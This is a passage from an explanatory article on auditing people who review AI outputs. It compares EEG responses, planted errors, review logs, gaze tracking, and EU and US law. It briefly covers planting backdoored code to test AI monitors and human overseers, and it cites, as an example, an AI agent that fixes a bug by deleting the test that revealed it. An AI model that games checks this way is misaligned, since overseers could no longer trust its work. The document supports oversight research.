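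This P3a differs from the one that probe sounds evoke. People had just committed to an answer and would soon rate the AI's reliability, so the icon was relevant to their task. A reviewer who concentrates on the AI's answers should have a larger P3a when one of them is unexpected, whereas the capacity account predicts that the same concentration makes the P3a to a probe sound, such as a bark, smaller. An auditor who interpreted both responses by the rules for probe sounds would therefore mistake an attentive reviewer for an inattentive one. The wave after a disagreement also peaked at 460 ms, about 100 ms later than in the driving studies.

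The response also depended on what people had answered. At 484 ms, disagreement added 2.36 microvolts after people had judged a face real, but only 0.07 after they had judged it fake. In AI review, equally attentive reviewers might likewise respond differently to the same surprise depending on whether they were leaning towards accepting or rejecting the output.

The researchers also found EEG activity that changed with people's trust. It occurred before the AI's answer appeared, while people were looking at the face. At one frontal electrode, in trials where people judged a face real and the AI agreed, brain activity correlated positively with changes in trust in 25 people and negatively in nine. A rule based on the majority would therefore predict the wrong direction of change in trust for about a quarter of the participants.

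Most reviewers don't commit to an answer before they see the output, so there is no clear moment of disagreement to measure. An employer could have them judge each case first, but then the log would show, without EEG, every disagreement and whether the reviewer stuck to their judgment.

### Attention that does not depend on an error

Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese (2026), in *Tracking Trust in Artificial Intelligence with EEG Measures of Visual Attention*, took a more promising approach for auditing. They measured the N2pc, a brain response that appears when someone directs attention to an object, whether or not the AI has made a mistake. It is a negative wave on the side of the head opposite the object.

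Participants had to find a line on a screen and report its orientation. On some trials they worked alone, and on others they could confirm or overrule an answer suggested by a simple algorithm, which the researchers described as AI. The N2pc was largest when people worked alone, smaller when the suggestions were unreliable, and smallest when they were very reliable. People therefore seem to have paid less attention to the line when they could trust the suggestion, but never stopped attending to it.

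In a second experiment, people had to remember items on one side of the screen while the algorithm was responsible for the other side. Brain activity during the memory interval suggested that they also remembered items from the algorithm's side, especially when the algorithm was unreliable.

The N2pc comes much closer to what an auditor wants to know, because it indicates whether people examined the evidence themselves before they confirmed an answer. It could in principle reveal a reviewer who approves correct outputs without looking. So far the only results come from a conference poster about simple displays. The method also requires the important object to be on one side of the screen, so it would be hard to use with someone reading a contract or a program, whose eyes move all over the text. A smaller N2pc doesn't prove carelessness either, since it can be sensible to give a reliable system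 less attention.

### Using the signal to correct the AI

Most work on brain responses to AI errors aims to improve the AI rather than to check whether the person is paying attention. In September 2026, KAIST in South Korea announced a method called Neural Value Alignment, developed with Microsoft Research Asia. The researchers recorded EEG from people watching an AI perform tasks. Brain responses differed depending on whether the AI pursued the wrong goal or pursued the right goal in an unexpected way. For example, if a person is thirsty, an AI that tidies the cup away has the wrong goal, while one that fetches a bottle may only be pursuing the right goal in an unexpected way.

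The researchers trained software to recognise the two kinds of mismatch, and designed an algorithm that changes the AI's goal in one case and its method in the other. In simulations, the AI adapted faster with both signals than with one, including when a person's goal suddenly changed. This distinction could be useful in AI review, where a reviewer might object that an agent fixed the wrong bug, or that it fixed the right bug by deleting the test that revealed it. The reviewer would still have to notice the problem.

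*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to text. The system records EEG while a user looks at a language model's output. If the signal suggests dissatisfaction, the model refines the output again. Otherwise, the user gets it unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) simulates the feedback a robot would get during training, using EEG from 12 people who watched a robot make mistakes.

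If a user's mind wanders and they miss an error, their EEG may contain no sign of dissatisfaction, and any system like these would treat this as approval. Mitchell and colleagues have the same worry about tired reviewers' clicks, and replacing the clicks with brain signals does not remove it. Such a system would need a separate measure of whether the person was attending at all, and probe sounds are one candidate.

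Error responses are also harder to decode outside simple experiments. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had people observe a maze task with feedback through sight, hearing and touch. Software recognised error responses less well when the feedback to different senses conflicted. A reviewer may get conflicting signals of a different kind, such as a green "all tests passed" message beside code that looks wrong.

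### Probe sounds and reviewers of AI outputs

None of these experiments used probe sounds. The experiments that used them involved driving, flying and other tasks, not AI review. Sankar and colleagues recorded EEG from people working with a chatbot, but without probe sounds. So the case for using probe sounds on people who review AI text, code or images still depends on evidence from other kinds of work.

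Researchers could test it directly by adding sounds to the task that Zhu and colleagues used. They would play a novel sound, such as a bark, once during each sentence, then compare the P3a to that sound between sentences whose errors people caught and sentences whose errors they missed. Unlike the response to the wrong word, the P3a to the sound does not require the person to notice the error, so it could in principle already be different before the person misses an error.

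The main difficulty would again be collecting enough missed errors. At seven misses per 60 errors, collecting 36 misses takes about 310 faulty sentences. With an equal number of accurate sentences and about 17 seconds per sentence, the experiment would last nearly three hours per person. Using errors hard enough for people to miss half of them would shorten it to about 40 minutes, but attentive people would miss many of those errors too, so a miss would be weaker evidence of inattention. Researchers could partly address this by varying the difficulty of the errors and occasionally asking people, straight after a sentence, what they had just been thinking about.

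## Auditing reviewers: planted errors, brain recordings, ratings and the law

An employer can also test detection directly, without recording brain activity, by putting known errors into a reviewer's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Some regulators already require this. American clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens of airport security officers. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite both in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* as models for AI companies, where people check a tiny share of what the companies' own AI agents do.

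Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and reporting the share that the automatic monitors and human reviewers together miss. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws, the monitors flag 60 for the reviewers, and the reviewers catch 48 of those. Together they miss 52, but the reviewers caught 80% of the flaws they saw, and an audit of the reviewers should use that figure. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, has planted failures to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

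### False threats in airport baggage

The best evidence on planted errors comes from airports. A system called threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a prohibited item, such as a gun, knife or bomb, to the image of a passenger's real bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. A screener's hit rate is the share of planted threats they catch. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must do extra training and pass a test before they resume screening.

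In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at one international airport over four years. The system added a false threat to about 2.9% of bags. They compared the hit rate with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint, to find out whether it reflects real skill.

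Screeners who caught more false threats also did better in the covert tests. For each standard deviation increase in hit rate, the odds of passing a covert test (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) were a little under 50% higher. That is the difference between passing 79% of covert tests, the average, and passing about 85%. The hit rate therefore helps rank screeners, but it overstates the share of real threats they catch, because they caught false threats more often than real ones.

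Part of the reason is that many false threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them from an airport where the average hit rate was 88%. About a third seemed unrealistic. Some items appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images in which the software had added the item to loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

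Planting false threats also changes the performance it is used to measure. Real bombs are extremely rare in baggage, and people are worse at finding rare targets, so airports add false ones partly to keep screeners watchful. Planted errors might likewise help reviewers catch more of an AI's real errors. But then the hit rate would not show how well the same reviewers do without planted errors.

### How many planted errors a verdict needs

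Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%. With another 20 errors, the result would probably have been slightly different, so an auditor needs a range as well as a percentage. If n is the number of planted errors, p the share caught, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the interval for their true catch rate is about 58% to 92%, so they may be missing two errors in five or only one in twelve. Comparing two reviewers is just as uncertain. If both catch 70% of errors in the long run, their scores on a set of 20 would still differ by four or more over a fifth of the time. For a reviewer who catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%.

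Buser and colleagues worked out how many false threats it takes to distinguish good screeners from poor ones. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have a reliability of

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r],

and the airport data followed this formula closely. On average, a reliability of 0.7 took 125 false threats per screener, 0.8 took 214, and 0.9 took 481. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for the individual. With only 20 false threats, k is 20/125 and the reliability is about 0.27.

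The P3a was much more reliable than that, at 0.74 over about ten weeks. This means that people's brain responses to novel sounds were fairly stable, but it isn't evidence that the P3a can identify who catches errors.

A screener can inspect hundreds of bags in a shift, but reviewing AI outputs is often slower. At six minutes per output and with errors planted in 2.9% of outputs, a reviewer would need about 69 hours to see 20 planted errors and about 740 hours, or more than four months of full-time reviewing, to see 214. Planting an error in every tenth output would shorten this to about five weeks, but the reviewer would spend a tenth of that time on outputs with planted errors. The airport numbers may not carry over exactly, because reliability also depends on how much reviewers differ from each other.

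The planted errors must also be hard enough to spot that they reveal differences between reviewers. Average hit rates at the airport rose towards 90% over the four years, which left little room for differences between screeners. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 false threats in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

Planted errors are much more practical for judging a whole team. If 50 reviewers each see 20 of them, the team's hit rate is based on 1,000 results. If the team catches 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat wider if the reviewers differ greatly in skill.

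### Clinicians who received wrong AI advice

Researchers have also planted errors in AI advice to clinicians. In these studies, a missed error often had causes other than inattention.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

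Biro and colleagues tested how 20 primary care physicians answered patient messages using AI-written draft replies. According to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of their 2025 paper, each physician received 18 messages with drafts, four of which contained errors, and could edit the drafts before sending them. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 physicians did not adequately address the errors. Some therefore seem to have edited a faulty draft without correcting the error, so a logged edit does not prove that the reviewer found the problem.

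Of these physicians, 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload and 75% considered the drafts safe. An employer relying on these ratings would probably have judged the tool a success.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), a trial in which 48 people classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Everyone learned beforehand that the AI had been right 96% of the time in earlier tests.

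The researchers had in fact edited the AI's recommendations. Across four blocks of ten recordings, the AI was right about nine, then six, then five, then none. In the last block, the sound wave shown on the screen also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to listen and give their own answer, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Psychologists call this second procedure *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think for themselves first.

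Participants were right 81% of the time in the first block, which was worse than the AI alone. In the last block, they were right 58% of the time, which was much better than the AI but worse than people had done without it. Cognitive forcing didn't help. In the last block, participants who had to answer before seeing the recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first.

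The answers that participants gave before seeing the recommendation did not become reliably less accurate from block to block, so they were evidently still listening. But they then gave up correct answers because the AI disagreed, and their confidence in their own first answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy may have led people to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

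A reviewer who misses a planted error may therefore have looked carefully, found the problem and deferred to the machine. An auditor can distinguish this from inattention by recording the reviewer's own judgement before the AI's answer appears. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that builds and tests software, recommends this step. It works for a diagnosis or a yes-or-no decision but is much harder for a program, because the reviewer would have to write one first.

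Asking people afterwards was a poor way to find out whether they had noticed the malfunction. Only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

The AI in the trial always got worse in the same order, so the effect of its errors is hard to separate from the effect of time. The drop to 0% coincided with the mismatched pictures, so nobody can tell which mattered more in the last block. Participants had no patient in front of them and no medical history to consult. In a hospital, they would have more information but more interruptions, and an AI's failures would probably be subtler.

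### Learning to spot the plants

Screeners sometimes recognise a false threat because it looks artificial, and people who review AI outputs could do the same with planted errors. If every planted error in a company's code is a reversed plus or minus sign, reviewers will learn to check the signs and may stop looking for anything else. They may also notice if the planted errors always arrive at the same time, such as on Tuesday mornings, or warn each other in a chat.

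According to *Covert Testing*, an archived page from the TSA's website, when officers consistently discover the testers' methods, the testers start again with harder ones. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its false threats every year, but hit rates still rose. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just seen the same images too often.

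A reviewer could also use another AI to check the outputs. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best one caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. A reviewer who pasted each output into such a system might pass the audit without reading any of them. An employer that only wants fewer errors may not mind, but the audit result would no longer be evidence of human oversight.

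The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, where he had removed information instead of adding something false. People who plant errors may find it more natural to insert a wrong number than to delete a necessary warning. If so, the audit would not test whether reviewers notice missing information. Nobody knows how closely Litvak's errors resemble those in real papers, and an employer would have the same difficulty knowing whether its planted errors resemble real ones.

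Tracking real errors avoids the need to make planted ones realistic. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record, for a sample of AI outputs, whether a person reviewed each one, which defects were found later, how severe they were and how long they took to find. But this method misses defects that nobody finds, and finding the others may take months. Using both planted and real errors would probably be more informative than using either alone.

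A reviewer can also get a perfect hit rate by rejecting everything. An auditor who counted the correct outputs that each reviewer rejects would detect this, and could calculate the d′ and criterion from the first section. The auditor could not do this with the airport data, because screeners also reject many bags over harmless items, such as a large bottle of water.

People who suspect a test behave differently, so planted errors probably overstate how well reviewers detect errors in everyday work, as Pistillo and colleagues note. Keeping the tests completely secret would be hard to reconcile with data protection law and would damage trust if reviewers found out. The screeners in the airport study knew that the system was monitoring them, and their hit rates were still useful for comparing one screener with another. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers that planted errors exist, but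 not when they will appear or what kind they will be.

The employer also has to make sure that a planted error does no harm if a reviewer approves it. An airport can remove a false gun from the image, but an approved bug may enter a working program unless the system blocks it automatically.

### Time, overrides and gaze

Logs are the easiest evidence to collect because the review software already records when a reviewer opened an output and what they decided. An extremely short review suggests that the reviewer did not read the whole output, since nobody can read 500 words in five seconds. Longer times are easy to fake, because a reviewer who knows that the employer checks them can leave the output open while doing something else.

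*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing how often reviewers override the AI with the AI's measured error rate. It treats an operator who never overrides a machine that makes errors as someone who is not reviewing. This rule works well for large numbers of outputs but poorly for small numbers. If 2% of outputs contain errors, a reviewer who checks 50 has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none. With 200 outputs, the chance is below 2%, so a lack of overrides is much more suspicious, although it may still mean that the reviewer finds the errors too difficult to spot. Reviewers could also meet an expected override rate by rejecting a few harmless outputs at random.

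*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate problems and whether they were able to change the outcome. Some organisations have what the paper calls "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally present but has too little time, information or authority to stop anything. If a manager always reverses a reviewer's rejections, even a fully attentive reviewer may start approving everything, and none of the measures of attention compared here would reveal the cause.

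An employer without an eye tracker could find out which parts of an output a reviewer looked at by hiding each part until the reviewer uncovers it. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had people uncover parts of simulated baggage images with a mouse, and measured how much of each image each person had seen before deciding. But constant uncovering would be irritating in a long document, and a reviewer who wanted to look diligent could sweep the mouse or their eyes over the whole page without reading it.

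| Measure | What it measures | Main cost | Effect on the work | How a reviewer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Share of known errors caught | Writing realistic errors and blocking the ones that get approved | Takes up review time, may make people more watchful | Learn what the plants look like, reject too much, or use another AI |
| Review time and overrides | Speed and how often the reviewer disagrees with the AI | Almost nothing | None, unless people change their habits because of it | Leave outputs open, reject some at random |
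| Gaze | Which parts of the output the eyes reached | An eye tracker and calibration | Slight, or considerable if people must uncover the text | Look over the page without reading |
| NASA-TLX | How demanding the review felt | A few minutes per batch | A short interruption after the batch | Give the ratings that the employer wants |
| P3a to probe sounds | Brain response to irrelevant sounds | EEG equipment, trained staff and about 17 minutes per value | Electrodes and frequent noises during the review | Listen to the sounds, or weaken the response by speaking |

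Faking a P3a takes more knowledge than faking a NASA-TLX rating, but the driving experiments suggest how a reviewer could try. Participants had a larger P3a when they were listening for a tone, so a reviewer who believed the employer wanted a large one could listen to the barks instead of reading. Having to speak reduced the P3a, so a reviewer who wanted a smaller one could murmur while working. Turning down the headphones or clenching the jaw could spoil the recording.

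Measuring the P3a also disturbs the work more than the other measures do. On the schedule used in the driving studies, a novel sound such as a bark could pull a reviewer's attention away from the output about every 11 seconds. An employer who played these sounds every day to protect the quality of reviews might make the reviews worse. An experiment could check this by comparing how many planted errors the same reviewers catch with and without the sounds.

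### Comparing groups with the P3a

An employer choosing between two review interfaces, or between short and long shifts, only needs to know which works better on average. The P3a is better suited to this than to judging individual reviewers, because averaging over many people reduces the effect of random variation in individual recordings.

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a field study that could serve as a model. For four months, 22 airport screeners worked in sessions of up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. The researchers tracked false threats and asked the screeners every three weeks how stressed and engaged they felt.

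In the long sessions, hit rates fell over time only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute. Screeners also sent fewer bags for manual search and decided more quickly as the session went on. Buser interprets this as a change in how readily they reported a threat, probably to save effort, rather than a loss of ability. The group with long sessions did not report more distress, but they could stop when they felt tired, and most sessions ended well before the hour was up.

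A similar study of AI reviewers could add probe sounds to a few sessions with volunteers. Planted errors would show whether detection fell, and the P3a might help explain why. If reviewers caught fewer errors late in a long shift and their P3a also shrank, drifting attention would be a plausible explanation. They may instead have been working harder to keep up if the P3a shrank but they caught just as many errors. Neither conclusion would be certain, because tiredness, familiarity with the sounds and other influences could also affect the P3a. Occasionally asking reviewers what they had just been thinking about would strengthen the interpretation.

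The test-track results give a rough idea of the number of volunteers needed. The change in a person's P3a between manual driving and Level 2 had a standard deviation of about 1.16 microvolts, and the average change was 0.39. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size with the usual 5% threshold, the number of people is

n = (2.8 × 1.16 / 0.39)² ≈ 69,

with each person recorded under both conditions. A large employer or several smaller ones could recruit 69 volunteers. For a single employee, the same difference would allow an auditor to guess the right condition only 57% of the time. Disciplining or dismissing someone on that basis would be indefensible, and EU law may not even allow the employer to make the recording.

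### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the Act's main rules on human oversight. It applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Most AI that writes code or summaries is not in this category.

The article mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its outputs, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

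Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Neither article requires anyone to measure an overseer's attention or sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An employer could teach reviewers about automation bias and still not know whether they detect errors. The participants in the heart-sound trial knew that the AI made some errors, but most did not notice when it got almost everything wrong. Planting errors is one way for an employer to check whether its oversight works, although the Act does not require it.

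These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, including hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including many medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028. As of December 2026, employers still have a year or more to work out how to show that their overseers are effective.

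### Does the ban on inferring emotions cover EEG?

Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the postponement does not affect it. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data here include data about a person's physiological characteristics obtained through technical processing, so EEG recordings probably qualify. The preamble lists happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction among its examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and mentions systems that detect fatigue in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The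 ban therefore doesn't cover an EEG system that only detects a reviewer's fatigue.

Attention is harder to classify because the Act doesn't list it as an emotion or a physical state. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission favours a broad interpretation of emotions. Its examples of banned practices include a school using an emotion recognition system to infer students' attention and interest. But the Commission accepts software that tracks where students look during an online exam, because the software doesn't infer emotions.

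An employer could argue that the size of a brain response to a bark is no more an emotion than the position of someone's eyes. That is reasonable if the system only reports microvolts. The argument is much weaker if software turns the recording into a score for "engagement", and would almost certainly fail if the score covered boredom or frustration. The Commission's example about schools makes any claim to measure attention legally risky, but its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

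The safety exception is unlikely to help most employers. According to the guidelines, it covers protecting life and health but not property. It might apply to monitoring someone who oversees an AI that controls a railway, but it would not apply to monitoring someone who checks refund calculations. It also doesn't permit general monitoring of stress at work.

The ban covers only AI systems, so whether it applies also depends on how the recordings are analysed. Averaging a few hundred brain responses and comparing the result with a fixed cut-off may be too simple to count as AI under the Act, but software trained to recognise inattentive people would count.

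Even if the ban does not cover such software, it will probably be a high-risk system, because that category includes AI that monitors and evaluates employees' performance and behaviour. From December 2027, the employer would have to inform workers and their representatives before using it, and Article 14 would require people to oversee it. Those people would also need to be attentive when checking the system's judgements about reviewers' attention.

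### Data protection and consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the analysis uses AI. An EEG recording linked to a named reviewer is personal data, so the employer needs a legal basis for it and must not collect more than the purpose requires. Health data have stricter protection, and an EEG can reveal information about health even if the employer isn't looking for it. It can show signs of epilepsy, and illness or medicine can affect the P3a. The employer would probably also have to assess the risks to employees in writing before recording starts.

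Under the GDPR, people must give consent freely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, doubts that employees can usually do this, because someone who fears for their job cannot easily refuse a request from their employer. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the board concluded that employers should not rely on consent as the legal basis for most data processing at work.

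An employer could instead claim a legitimate interest in checking the quality of reviews. It would then have to show that the recording is necessary and that its interest outweighs the employees' rights. That case is difficult to make because planted errors test detection more directly, without recording anyone's brain. The GDPR also applies to planted errors, since a named reviewer's hit rate is personal data, but they are far easier to justify.

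By the end of 2025, four US states (Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut) had passed laws that specifically protect neural data. Most of these laws give reviewers little protection. Those in Colorado and Connecticut protect consumers and exclude people acting as employees, and Colorado's covers neural data only if a company uses or intends to use it for identification.

California's law covers employees of the businesses it applies to. It defines neural data as information obtained by measuring nervous system activity, which includes a P3a recording but not conclusions drawn from click times or gaze. Employees can find out what their employer has collected and limit some uses of it, but the employer doesn't need their consent before recording.

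UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. In it, UNESCO warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them, and calls for explicit consent and full transparency. The recommendation does not bind employers, but governments may draw on it when they write laws.

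Employees can consent freely if refusing has no consequences. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a film crew working in part of an office. Employees who do not want to be filmed can use similar desks elsewhere in the building without penalty, so those who stay can give valid consent. A study of review interfaces could apply the same principle by having an outside research team recruit the volunteers, keep the recordings and never tell the employer who had refused. Reviewers who declined would do the same work without electrodes. The employer would receive only averages for groups large enough that it could not work out any individual's result.
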